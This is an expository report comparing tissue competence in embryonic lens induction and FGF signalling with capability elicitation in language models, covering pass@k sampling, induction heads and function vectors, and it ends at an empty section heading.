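# Receptor competence as an analogy for capability elicitation: does a model's response to an input depend on structure it already has?

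## What is competence in a cell, and what is elicitation in a language model?

In developmental biology, competence is a cell's ability to respond to a particular signal. An embryo builds its organs largely through signals between neighbouring groups of cells, and a signal that changes the fate of one group may leave another unchanged. Dawid (2004), in *Organizing the Vertebrate Embryo*, calls such a change induction and says that it requires competence in the receiving cells. In AI evaluation, elicitation is any attempt to get a model's best possible performance on a task, by prompting, tools, sampling or training. In both fields, when an input produces no useful response, it can be unclear whether the input was wrong or the system lacked what it needed to use it.

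### The frog lens

The lens of the eye is the classic example. Early in development, a pouch of the brain called the optic vesicle grows outwards until it touches the ectoderm, the outer layer of the embryo. The vesicle becomes the retina, and the ectoderm above it thickens, folds inwards and becomes the lens. *Induction and Competence* (Gilbert, 2000) explains that if a researcher moves the vesicle of the frog *Xenopus laevis* to an abnormal place under the ectoderm of the head, a lens will form there, but under the ectoderm of the flank or belly, the same vesicle produces no lens. The vesicle is the inducer, the tissue that sends a signal, and the ectoderm is the responder, the tissue whose development the signal changes. Since the inducer is the same in each place, the results must differ because head ectoderm is competent to form a lens and flank or belly ectoderm is not.

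The embryologist Conrad Waddington dated the term "competence" to his own 1932 article, although Gilbert credits it to a 1940 work by Waddington. The earlier date appears in Waddington's *The Origin of Competence for Lens Formation in the Amphibia*, which reached its journal in October 1935. He described competent tissue as an "unstable system" that can change along at least two paths, and the inducer determines which one it takes. In this view, competence is always competence for something, and it has a beginning and an end. An experimenter can easily find the end by applying the signal later and later until the tissue stops reacting. The beginning is much harder to find because a chemical signal might soak into tissue that is not yet competent, stay there after the experimenter has removed the source, and act once competence arises.

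Waddington also studied what competence depends on. He grafted eye tissue into nineteen pieces of newt ectoderm that had developed in isolation, and seven formed a lens. In at least five others, the eye tissue touched the ectoderm but no lens formed. Those five had stayed compact lumps, while the pieces that responded had thin walls, so he concluded that the ectoderm becomes competent only when it spreads into a thin sheet.

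Results of this kind later turned out to need a control that the early embryologists rarely used. Older reports described lenses forming even from belly ectoderm. Grainger, Henry and Henderson (1988), in *Reinvestigation of the role of the optic vesicle in embryonic lens induction*, noticed that cells already on their way to becoming lens tend to stick to the vesicle, travel with it, and make a lens in the new location. The lens then looks like a response by the host when it is really the donor's own tissue. Once they labelled the cells with a tracer, so that they could see whose cells had built each lens, the vesicle elicited none from flank or belly ectoderm. (Waddington worked without a tracer, so his seven lenses are open to the same doubt.)

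Their result confirms the contrast between head and flank, but it undermines the idea that one signal from the vesicle makes a lens. Servetnick, Cook and Grainger (1996), in *Lens induction in axolotls*, tested that idea in the Mexican axolotl, a salamander. They took ectoderm from embryos at the gastrula stage, when the body's layers are forming, and moved it to the future lens region of older embryos. When the host was so old that only the vesicle's signal remained, 1 transplant in 40 formed a lens. In younger hosts, where the ectoderm also received earlier signals, 6 of 15 transplants from mid-gastrula donors formed a lens, but none of the 14 from the earliest donors did. In the frog *Xenopus*, the ectoderm can begin a lens response for only about two to three hours, a shorter period than in the axolotl, and its fate is settled before the vesicle touches it. Servetnick and colleagues conclude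 that the vesicle is neither necessary nor sufficient for lens formation in *Xenopus*.

Earlier signals had therefore prepared the head ectoderm in the transplant experiment to respond. Gilbert calls competence "an actively acquired condition" and lists tissues that signal to the future lens before the vesicle arrives, including the front of the neural plate, which becomes the brain. One sign of this preparation is the protein Pax6, which head ectoderm makes and flank ectoderm does not. Gilbert also warns that species differ, and that in some the entire ectoderm can respond. Servetnick and colleagues suspect that much of this apparent variety comes from differences in experimental method.

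### From receptor to gene

Inducers often act through paracrine factors, proteins that a cell releases and that affect nearby cells. A responder detects such a factor with a receptor, a protein that spans the cell's outer membrane. Gilbert's *Cell Surface Receptors and Their Signal Transduction Pathways* (2000) describes how these receptors commonly work. The factor binds to the part of the receptor outside the cell, which changes the receptor's shape and activates the part inside. This starts a signalling cascade, a chain of molecular steps that changes which genes the cell transcribes (copies into RNA as the first stage of making proteins).

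Fibroblast growth factor (FGF) is a good signal to follow because the developing lens depends on it, though it is one of several such signals. Another is BMP-4. According to *Insights into Bone Morphogenetic Protein—(BMP-) Signaling in Ocular Lens Biology and Pathology*, mice that lack BMP-4 form no lens even though the optic vesicle touches the head ectoderm, but beads soaked in BMP-4 cannot replace the vesicle.

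1. FGF binds its receptor. Stable binding also requires heparan sulfate proteoglycans, sugar-bearing proteins at the cell surface, as Oxford University Press' *Downstream Events of the FGF Signal Transduction Cascade* explains. A cell without the receptor can sit in a bath of FGF and remain as it was. Makrides, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Jack of all trades, master of each*, report that in mice the disruption of two FGF receptors, or of these helper molecules, blocks normal lens induction.

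2. Two receptors pair up, and each attaches phosphate groups to the inner part of the other. A receptor with no working inner part still binds FGF, but the signal stops at the membrane. Experimenters made frog embryos produce a truncated receptor of this kind in *Expression of a dominant negative mutant of the FGF receptor* (1991). It disabled the normal receptors as well, and tissue from those embryos no longer formed mesoderm, the middle layer that gives rise to muscle, in response to FGF.

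3. The active receptors phosphorylate a docking protein, FRS2. An adaptor protein, GRB2, binds to FRS2 and brings with it SOS, the protein that will switch on Ras. *FGF-Mediated Axon Guidance*, a review of how nerve fibres grow, sets out this order. FRS2 has to sit at the membrane, where a fatty tail anchors it. The experiments in *A lipid-anchored Grb2-binding protein* (1997) showed that without the tail FRS2 does not recruit GRB2 and SOS, and the later steps fail.

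4. SOS makes Ras exchange a molecule of GDP for one of GTP. Ras is a switch, off while it holds GDP and on while it holds GTP. Without SOS it stays mostly off. It also has to switch off again, and a second protein speeds this up by helping Ras to break down the GTP. Too much signal can be as damaging as too little: mice without Nf1, a protein that restrains Ras, also fail to form a lens, and Makrides and colleagues describe how a drug that inhibits a later step reverses the failure.

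5. Active Ras draws the enzyme Raf to the membrane and activates it. Raf phosphorylates MEK, and MEK phosphorylates ERK, a member of the MAP kinase family. A break anywhere in this relay leaves ERK idle, however much FGF has bound outside. LaBonne, Burke and Whitman (1995), in *Role of MAP kinase in mesoderm induction and axial patterning*, gave frog embryos an enzyme that strips the activating phosphates from MAP kinase, and FGF no longer induced mesoderm. Inhibitory forms of Ras and Raf had the same effect in earlier work.

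6. ERK enters the nucleus and phosphorylates transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA and turn genes up or down. If the cell does not make the right transcription factors, ERK is active but the genes that depend on them do not change.

A cell may therefore have a working FGF receptor and still fail to respond, because FRS2 is not anchored to the cell membrane or because a transcription factor is missing. An observer who sees only the lack of response can't tell which of these caused it.

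The strength of the signal inside the cell matters too. LaBonne and colleagues bypassed the receptor by giving embryos permanently active versions of enzymes that act after it in the pathway. An altered MAP kinase raised activity in the pathway about threefold and switched on an early mesoderm gene. An altered MEK raised it about fifteenfold, and the tissue went on to express muscle actin, a marker of mature muscle. The weaker signal may have started a response that it could not complete, though LaBonne and colleagues do not rule out that MEK also acts through another target.

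The same intact cascade has different effects in different tissues, because a cell's response to FGF also depends on what earlier development has left in the cell. Makrides and colleagues compare the lens with the tear gland, which also needs FGF. In both tissues, ERK acts on a family of transcription factors called Pea3. The tear gland needs these factors to bud, but removing them from the lens makes its cells mature faster.

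### Signals that instruct and signals that permit

In 1968 the biologist Howard Holtzer divided inductive signals into two kinds, as Gilbert explains in his chapter on induction. A responding cell needs an instructive signal to start expressing new genes, and cannot develop in that particular way without it. A permissive signal lets an already determined fate appear. For example, many tissues develop only on a solid surface that contains the protein fibronectin or laminin, but the surface doesn't affect which type of cell results.

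Removing the signal does not distinguish the two, since development stops in either case. Gilbert cites a fuller test by Norman Wessells from 1977. In it, tissue B develops in a certain way when tissue A is present, but not when A is absent or when another tissue, C, replaces it. If almost anything can replace A, then A was probably supplying conditions, and the specific content was already in B.

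Gilbert classes the optic vesicle as instructive when it makes a new region of head ectoderm form a lens. *Permissive and directive interactions in lens induction* describes experiments on chick embryos by the embryologist Mizuno in which, after an early preparatory step, even tissues unrelated to the eye, such as liver and gizzard, could trigger a lens. By Wessells' test, this late trigger looks closer to permissive than instructive, and whatever made the ectoderm specifically lens-forming had already acted.

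Other signals are instructive. The outer skin of a chick will grow wing feathers, thigh feathers, or scales and claws, depending on which part of the body the underlying tissue came from. But an instructive signal does not contain the plan for the structure it induces. In 1932 Hans Spemann and Oscar Schotté transplanted flank ectoderm between frog and newt embryos, placing it where the host's mouth would form. The newt larvae grew frog-like mouths with suckers, and the tadpoles grew the teeth and balancers of a newt. The host's signals caused the transplanted tissue to form mouth structures, but the tissue's own genes determined which species' structures it could form.

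The same molecule can be the inducer in one setting and part of the responder's competence in another. Frog tissue forms mesoderm in response to a different factor, activin, which does not noticeably activate MAP kinase. LaBonne and colleagues found that activin still depends on a low, steady level of MAP kinase activity, which FGF maintains. They concluded that FGF was keeping the tissue responsive to activin rather than acting instructively. *FGF is a prospective competence factor* similarly reports that when a truncated receptor blocks FGF signalling, activin no longer induces the full range of mesodermal genes. A weak response to activin may therefore result from a lack of FGF signalling rather than a problem with the activin.

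### Weights, prompts and training

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The calculation depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model.

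A prompt is the text that someone gives a trained model, including any instructions, examples or documents. It changes what the model computes for that response but doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also changes the weights, but the developer doesn't have to supply example answers. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks each one (for example, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests), and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

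Elicitation can use any of these methods. Its usual target is a latent capability, which is an ability that the model's existing weights support but ordinary prompts do not bring out. Suppose a model gets a long multiplication wrong when prompted for only the answer, but right when prompted to show its working. The weights were the same both times, so the first failure did not show that the model was unable to multiply.

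This inference is harder to make when a model succeeds only after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have taught the model an ability it lacked, and the higher score alone is not enough to tell which.

Sampling is the simplest form of elicitation to put into numbers. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so repeated attempts at a problem differ. If each attempt is correct with probability p and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

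pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 64, a model has about a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once. With p at one in ten thousand, the same 64 attempts give only a 0.6% chance, and if p is exactly zero, no amount of sampling helps. Even at p = 1%, the model fails all 64 attempts slightly more than half the time, and its record is then the same as that of a model that can never succeed.

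In practice p is unknown, but an evaluator can estimate pass@k by drawing n answers and counting the number correct, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a set of problems, the evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results. If half the problems have p = 2% and half have p = 0, the average pass@64 is about 36%, whereas using the average success rate of 1% would give 47%.

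Pass@k means little where answers are easy to guess, because blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options reaches a pass@64 of almost 100%. It also counts a success if any sample is correct, but someone who wants to use the correct answer still has to recognise it.

### Three meanings of "competence"

Competence has other technical meanings, and two of them could easily cause confusion in a comparison between cells and models. In bacteriology, a competent cell can take up DNA from its surroundings. Some species do this naturally, and others can do it after laboratory treatment. A competent bacterium can therefore gain new genes, whereas the signal from the optic vesicle changes which genes the embryo's competent ectoderm uses without adding any.

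In linguistics, competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky contrasted it with performance, the actual use of that knowledge, including slips and lapses of memory. People who argue that a model "really can" do something it has just failed to do often have this contrast in mind, and it is close to the idea of a latent capability. Embryologists use the term more narrowly. A tissue is competent to respond to a particular signal at a particular time, so calling it competent only makes sense if we say for what. In this report, "competence" has the embryologist's meaning unless the text says otherwise.

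In a model, the counterpart of competence is prerequisite structure, which is whatever must already be in the weights for an input or a training signal to have its effect. Flank ectoderm does not respond to a signal that turns head ectoderm into a lens. Similarly, a prompt or a course of training that greatly changes one model's behavior may have little effect on another's. What did the tissue or model need to have beforehand, and how can an observer who sees only the missing response tell which part was absent?

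## How do biologists find out which link in a cell's response is missing?

To explain a missing response, biologists usually change one part of the system, such as a whole tissue or a single gene, and keep everything else normal. They can remove that part from an embryo that responds or supply it to one that doesn't. Each method can't rule out some causes, so the best-understood cases have evidence from several methods.

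### Exchanging tissues

Rats with two defective copies of the Pax6 gene develop without a nose or eyes, and the eyes are missing partly because no lens forms. Biologists can't tell why from the embryo alone, because all its cells carry the defect. The optic vesicle (the inducer) and the head ectoderm (the responder) both normally make Pax6, so either the vesicle sends no usable signal or the ectoderm cannot respond to it.

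Gilbert recounts that in 1994 Fujiwara and colleagues separated the ectoderm from the vesicle and paired mutant tissue with normal tissue. Mutant ectoderm formed no lens when joined to a normal vesicle, but normal ectoderm did form one when joined to a mutant vesicle. The defect was therefore in the ectoderm, the responding tissue. The first pairing alone would not have ruled out a defect in the vesicle as well.

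Spemann and Schotté's transplants between frogs and newts had a similar design, but used healthy tissue with no link missing. The frog tissue responded to the newt's signals, so the signal, receptor and cascade must have been similar enough in the two animals to work together. But it formed frog mouthparts, so an observer who looked only for newt teeth would have recorded a failure.

### Following the response until it stops

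Exchanging tissues can show which one is at fault, but not how far the response got before it failed. To find that out, Ashery-Padan, Marquardt and colleagues (2000), in *Pax6 activity in the lens primordium is required for lens formation*, removed Pax6 from the surface ectoderm of mouse embryos and left it in the optic vesicle. They put a short marker sequence on each side of an essential part of the gene, then bred these mice with others that make Cre, an enzyme that cuts out the DNA between two such markers. In the developing eye, only the surface ectoderm made Cre. The ectoderm still contained Pax6 on the ninth day of gestation, when the vesicle first touches it, but had none half a day later.

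The researchers then looked for the normal signs of lens formation in the order they appear. One of the earliest is a rise in the transcription factor Sox2, which happened as usual. Next, the ectoderm should have thickened and begun to make two more factors, Six3 and Prox1. It did neither, and a day later it contained no detectable αA-crystallin, a lens protein. The ectoderm had evidently received the vesicle's signal and begun to respond, but failed at a later step.

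In mice that never have any Pax6, even Sox2 does not rise. Lens formation therefore depends on Pax6 at more than one point, which complicates Gilbert's description of it as a competence factor. If a rise in Sox2 counts as a response, the altered ectoderm was competent to respond to the vesicle but could not go on to make a lens. The results from the altered ectoderm also don't establish where Pax6 acts first. Both the ectoderm and the vesicle still contained Pax6 when the response began, so Ashery-Padan and colleagues could not tell which tissue's Pax6 the rise in Sox2 depends on.

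Their mice also reveal a limit of the rat experiment. In mice without any Pax6, the vesicle reaches the ectoderm but then loses contact with it. When only the ectoderm lacks Pax6, the two stay together, so the vesicle must need its own Pax6 to remain attached. The rat experiment showed that a mutant vesicle can still produce the signal, but the tissues were joined by hand. It was not designed to detect a loss of contact, which matters in the intact embryo. Later work on mice found that vesicles without Pax6 are inefficient inducers, perhaps because of poor contact.

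What biologists measure also matters. Because the vesicle was normal, Ashery-Padan and colleagues could see how a retina develops without a lens. It formed all its major types of nerve cell, but each eye contained several separate retinas. The retina evidently needs the lens to keep it single and in the right place, and biologists who tested only for retinal cells would have missed this.

Besides removing a part, biologists can supply a missing one and see whether the response returns. *BMP4 is essential for lens induction in the mouse embryo* describes an experiment on cultured eye tissue from mouse embryos that lacked BMP-4. Applying BMP-4 protein to the optic vesicle raised Sox2 in the ectoderm and allowed lens induction to go ahead. This showed that the ectoderm could already respond and lacked only the BMP-4 signal.

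A successful rescue identifies a missing part, but that part may not be enough by itself. BMP-4 beads cannot replace the vesicle, so the vesicle must contribute something besides BMP-4. Gilbert describes a second factor from the vesicle, still unidentified when he wrote, that makes the ectoderm produce another transcription factor, L-Maf.

### Competence that earlier signals build up

Experimenters can also give a tissue competence that it lacked. Gilbert reports that incubating ectoderm next to the front of the neural plate makes it able to respond to the optic vesicle. Studies of amphibians suggest that in the embryo, the future throat lining and the tissue that will form the heart signal to the ectoderm before the neural plate does, during the gastrula stage. Removal and transplant experiments on a salamander indicate that the effects of these signals add up.

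The vesicle acts last, and Gilbert compares it to the player who kicks the winning goal in a soccer match. This timing helps explain why embryologists gave it so much credit. If they remove the vesicle and no lens forms, the vesicle looks like the cause, but the earlier signals have already acted and can no longer be removed. In some amphibians, however, a small lens forms even after an experimenter removes the eye rudiment, as Grainger and colleagues note. Researchers knew of such "free" lenses by 1905.

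The clearest way to find out what earlier signals have done is to isolate the responding tissue and give it no further inducer. Sullivan, Braunstein and colleagues (2004), in *A re-examination of lens induction in chicken embryos*, cut ectoderm from chick embryos at about the time the optic vesicle comes into close contact with it, and cultured the pieces alone for five days. They tested for delta-crystallin, the major lens protein in chicks. Over 90% of the pieces from the future lens region made it, as did all eight pieces taken from that region at a younger stage, before close contact. So did 97% of the pieces from the underside of the head, which would not normally form a lens. Ectoderm from the trunk made none.

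Sullivan and colleagues had to consider whether the culture medium was acting as an inducer, since it contained serum and chick embryo extract. In medium without serum or extract, 40% of the future lens pieces and 50% of the pieces from the underside of the head still made lens protein, although the tissue grew poorly. The medium therefore helped, but it can't account for the difference between head and trunk, which already existed when the experimenters removed the tissue.

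The effects of other signals also depend on a tissue's history. Activin, for example, can produce different cell types at different concentrations. *WNT signaling memory is required for ACTIVIN to function as a morphogen* describes experiments on human gastruloids, which are groups of stem cells that imitate part of early development. Activin has this graded effect on gastruloid cells only if they have previously received a different signal, WNT.

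### Responses that something holds back

Much of the head can make lens tissue, but an embryo forms a lens only over each vesicle. Sullivan and colleagues suspected that the mesenchyme, the loosely packed tissue under the rest of the head ectoderm, blocks lens formation elsewhere. When they cultured 30 slices of head with the mesenchyme still attached, none made lens protein. After they loosened the attachment with an enzyme, 28% did, compared with 97% for ectoderm they had peeled off completely. They also tested putting the mesenchyme back on smaller pieces of separated ectoderm. About half of these pieces made lens protein alone, but none did with the mesenchyme.

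The ectoderm in the intact slices had everything it needed to make lens protein, but another tissue suppressed its response. More of the inducing signal might not have helped. No mesenchyme lies between the vesicle and the future lens, so the vesicle may contribute partly by keeping the inhibiting tissue out. Sullivan and colleagues could not say whether the vesicle also sends a positive signal.

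However, the suppression depended on the culture medium. Without embryo extract, about 60% of the pieces made lens protein even with mesenchyme present, and when serum was scarce too, the mesenchyme had no inhibiting effect. Sullivan and colleagues left two explanations open. The rich medium may be the closest to conditions in the embryo, or the extract may itself contain an inhibitor.

Evidence from mice also suggests that a protein can block lens formation. Mice without a gene called Rx develop neither retina nor lens, although the lens itself does not use Rx. *Eye formation in the absence of retina* reports that lenses formed in such mice after the experimenters eliminated the protein beta-catenin from the head ectoderm. So the ectoderm could make a lens without the retina, its presumed inducer, once beta-catenin was no longer stopping it.

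### Apparent responses that come from the wrong cells

All these methods assume that a lens in the responding tissue is made of that tissue's own cells. The stray donor cells that Grainger and colleagues found show that this assumption can be badly wrong. They repeated the transplants in *Xenopus* and in *Rana palustris*, the frog in which the embryologist Warren Lewis had reported the original result in 1904. Under conditions similar to his, the vesicle alone induced no lens in the host's ectoderm. This is a strong reason to doubt the older reports. But Grainger and colleagues didn't re-examine the early specimens, so their result can't establish where the cells in any particular specimen came from.

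A similar dispute arose over chicks. *Permissive and directive interactions in lens induction* (1978) reported lens-like structures in over 60% of cultures that combined optic vesicles with trunk ectoderm. Sullivan and colleagues followed the same procedure as closely as they could. Across all their combinations of vesicle and trunk ectoderm, 4 of 151 cultures made lens protein.

Sullivan and colleagues suggest several explanations for the difference. The 1978 experiments identified lens tissue with an antibody against total lens protein, which may have reacted with something not specific to the lens. Some future lens ectoderm may also have stayed on the vesicles. The earlier experimenter had tried to exclude this by combining tissue from chicks and quails, whose cells can be told apart. But Sullivan and colleagues point out that only some of the experiments included this check, and that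 it was apparently never used on the same specimens as the lens antibody. If so, no single specimen showed both that the structure was a lens and that the trunk ectoderm had made it.

The low success rate in the repeat is also hard to interpret. Trunk ectoderm from embryos of that age may be too old to respond to any lens inducer, in which case its failure shows little about whether the vesicle can induce a lens. Head ectoderm is no better for testing this, because it forms lens tissue without a vesicle. Sullivan and colleagues also tried tissue from much younger embryos, and none of the 12 cultures responded, but they doubted that this tissue was suitable either. A fair test of an inducer needs tissue that can respond but has not already started to, and they had not found any in chicks.

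Stray cells matter most when the claim is surprising. Gilbert mentions that tissue from a mouse's developing molar may be able to induce teeth in the jaw of a bird. Stray mouse cells could form teeth themselves, so an experimenter would have to show that the tooth-forming cells came from the bird.

### Competence that ends with age

Frog ectoderm is a well-documented case of lost competence, and researchers have partly traced the loss within the cell. In 1985 Dale and colleagues found that tissue from the top of the blastula, the hollow ball of cells that precedes the gastrula, formed mesoderm in response to an inducer, but the same tissue from an early gastrula did not. According to the review *Molecular specification of germ layers in vertebrate embryos*, separated cells also lose their competence, so the loss does not require communication with neighbouring cells. The loss also occurs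 when a drug stops the cells from making new proteins.

The inducers here are activin and a related signal, Nodal. Their receptors add phosphate to a protein called Smad2, which enters the nucleus and helps switch on mesodermal genes. One of these is *Brachyury*, which codes for a transcription factor needed to form mesoderm. The review gives two explanations for why older cells stop responding. The first, from John Gurdon's laboratory, is that older cells add phosphate to a second site on Smad2, which keeps the protein out of the nucleus.

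The other explanation concerns chromatin, which is DNA together with the proteins that package it. DNA winds around core histones, and a linker histone helps hold it in place. A frog embryo starts with a linker histone from the egg and later replaces it with the ordinary form, H1. Experimenters reported in 1997 that this replacement causes the loss of competence, because H1 silences genes that mesoderm needs. When they made embryos accumulate H1 early, the tissue stopped responding early. The drug experiment is some evidence against this explanation, since the cells have to make H1, but they may already have made enough before the drug took effect.

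Later experiments tested the chromatin explanation by reducing the core histone H3, which appears to let more H1 bind to the DNA. The researchers first had to find out whether the problem was in the tissue that sends the mesoderm-inducing signals or the tissue that responds to them. In an eight-cell frog embryo, the lower four cells give rise to the signaling tissue, and the upper four to the responding tissue that Dale and colleagues tested. Reducing H3 in the lower cells did little harm, and 39 of 40 embryos developed well past the gastrula stage. Reducing it in the upper cells stopped development during that stage. Tissue from the tops of H3-depleted embryos also failed to switch on *Brachyury* in response to activin.

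These embryos nevertheless contained normal amounts of phosphorylated Smad2, so their receptors and the first step of the cascade were working. When the researchers reduced H1 as well as H3, *Brachyury* activity increased in 30 of 37 embryos, and development continued for longer before it stopped. The recovery was partial, but it's good evidence that chromatin can block a response even when the cell has detected the signal. The result does not rule out Gurdon's explanation for the normal loss with age, because the measurement of phosphorylated Smad2 did not show how much of it had reached the nucleus.

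Experimenters can also bypass the early steps. Late-gastrula ectoderm no longer forms mesoderm in response to activin, but according to the review, it still does if they supply the Brachyury protein directly. A permanently active form of Smad2 also switched on *myoD*, a gene involved in muscle formation, in tissue that would normally become nervous system. The chromatin of these older cells therefore leaves some mesodermal genes at least partly accessible, although a large artificial supply of protein may overcome a barrier that the natural signal cannot.

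Sometimes a different natural signal produces the missing response. The cells at the bottom of the frog blastula release mesoderm inducers but become endoderm, the layer that forms the gut. In *FGF is a prospective competence factor*, activin did not make these cells switch on *Brachyury*, *MyoD* or the gene for muscle actin. Low levels of FGF did, even though the cells make little of the FGF receptor. The cells could therefore use those genes even though they did not respond to activin.

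## Which parts of a language model could correspond to receptor, cascade and response?

The candidates for receptor, cascade and response in a language model are parts of the transformer, the type of network behind most current models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers called the internal state, and every layer reads those numbers and adds to them. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head gives some earlier tokens more weight than others and copies information from them. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the numbers at one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for each possible next token.

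The table pairs three steps in a cell's response with steps that a transformer may need in order to use a prompt. The pairing is only a hypothesis.

| Step in the cell | Possible counterpart in the model | Evidence that this part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A receptor detects the signal | Components that recognise the cue in the prompt | The cue leaves no usable trace in the internal state, but the model succeeds if a researcher inserts the signal that recognition would normally produce |
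| A signalling cascade carries it to the genes | Components that carry the result to the layers that need it | Earlier layers register the cue and later layers do not, and inserting the signal into the later layers restores the answer |
| The cell transcribes genes and makes their products | Components that perform the operation and make the right tokens more probable | The right signal reaches these layers, naturally or by insertion, and the answer still does not appear |

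The last row is the hardest to establish because inserting a wrong or incomplete signal also produces no answer, as when BMP-4 beads failed to replace the optic vesicle.

### A worked case: induction heads

One mechanism that researchers understand well enough to try the mapping on is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token.

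1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came before.

2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with those records. The record at "sat" matches, so the head gives that position most of its attention.

3. The induction head copies the identity of "sat" to the current position, which makes "sat" a more probable next token.

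The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving the model a string of random tokens twice. They measure prefix matching, which is how much attention a head gives to the token that followed the current one last time, and copying, which is whether the head makes that token more probable. In the table's terms, prefix matching belongs to recognition and copying to the output. The pair of heads needs two layers, and the same research group had found induction heads in two-layer models but none in one-layer models.

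Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads explain much more than literal repetition. In-context learning is a model's use of information in the prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. During training, this difference grew sharply in the same short period that induction heads appeared. Changing the architecture in ways that altered when the heads could form also changed when the difference grew. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but their evidence for those models was mainly correlational.

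### Function vectors as the carried signal

Copying can't explain every use of examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should produce "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. The examples show which task to do, and something has to carry that information to the layers that retrieve the capital. Groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel proposed a candidate in 2023 and 2024, called a function vector or a task vector. It is a list of numbers that represents the task, and researchers can extract it from a model and put it back in.

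Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used Todd's method to find the heads that carry this information. They averaged a head's output over many correct prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompts no longer showed what the task was, and replaced the head's output on these shuffled prompts with the average. If this made the right answer more probable, the head was carrying information about the task.

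The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the strongest of these heads. Yin and Steinhardt added it to the model's internal state, about a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed shuffled prompts. In most models, this restored most of the lost accuracy. Like the permanently active enzymes that LaBonne and colleagues used, the vector bypasses the receptor step. The same vector works for different questions within a task, so it can't simply contain the answer. The model must combine it with the question and with what the weights already store.

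One model, Pythia 2.8B, recovered much less. It does better when the examples are correct, so it has at least some of the necessary operations, although the result with the inserted vector alone would suggest that an operation is missing (the last row of the table). The problem may be the extracted vector or the place where the researchers added it. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the model's unusually small attention heads are part of the reason.

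Yin and Steinhardt's main result revises the 2022 account. They tested twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, giving each one ten examples of a task and a new question. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. But some heads score fairly highly on both measures, so removing induction heads can also remove part of the function-vector mechanism. When they left the strongest 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

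On Olsson's measure, which compares early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The two studies had used "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities. Anyone who claims that a model lacks the structure for in-context learning therefore has to specify which ability they mean.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction. In a standard model with about 3 billion weights, function-vector heads again mattered more than induction heads for learning a task from examples. The same was true of a "grown" model, which starts with few layers and duplicates them during training, and a "looped" model, which applies some of its layers more than once, but both depended on induction heads more than the standard model did. Two models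 may therefore rely on the same parts to different degrees when doing the same task.

Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to predict artificial token sequences from patterns in the prompt. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance. A 3-billion-weight model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

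### Changing how the heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier scored highly as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction helps the model develop the function-vector mechanism. If so, induction would resemble the early signals that make ectoderm competent to respond to the optic vesicle. But the order in which the heads appear doesn't by itself show that function-vector heads depend on induction heads.

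Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training one model with a billion weights in the usual way and another with no training signal from tokens it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair, which made up about 32% of all tokens. At step 5,000, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the altered one with 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5%, so the altered model's poor copying did not come from having less training signal.

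The altered model still learned tasks like the one with capital cities. Across 34 tasks whose answers the model has to generate itself, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that shared the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ability also appeared at about the same time in both models. This is good evidence that tasks of this kind do not need the usual burst of induction heads first. They may still need some induction, because some weak prefix matching survived in the altered model, and the main comparison used a single training run of each model.

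Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads in each model with the strongest prefix matching. In the altered model, six of them still attended to the right place but made the correct token less probable, compared with two in the ordinary model. These six heads are a little like the truncated FGF receptor, which binds its signal but passes nothing on. A researcher who looked only at attention would have counted the mechanism as present.

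Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, controlled the formation of induction heads more directly. In a model with 3 million parameters, they identified the tokens in the training data that most involve repeated patterns and changed the weight given to those tokens in training. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of four, they formed earlier and matched more strongly, and there were often three of them, while normal training usually produced one.

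Wang and Murfet compare their method to the use of morphogens, substances that guide how cells develop, and say that a small change at the right time can have a large effect. Their experiments altered the data from the start of training, so they did not test whether timing matters. The signal in their comparison is the training data, which corresponds more closely to the early signals that build competence than to a prompt given to a finished model.

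### Embryology as a way to study networks

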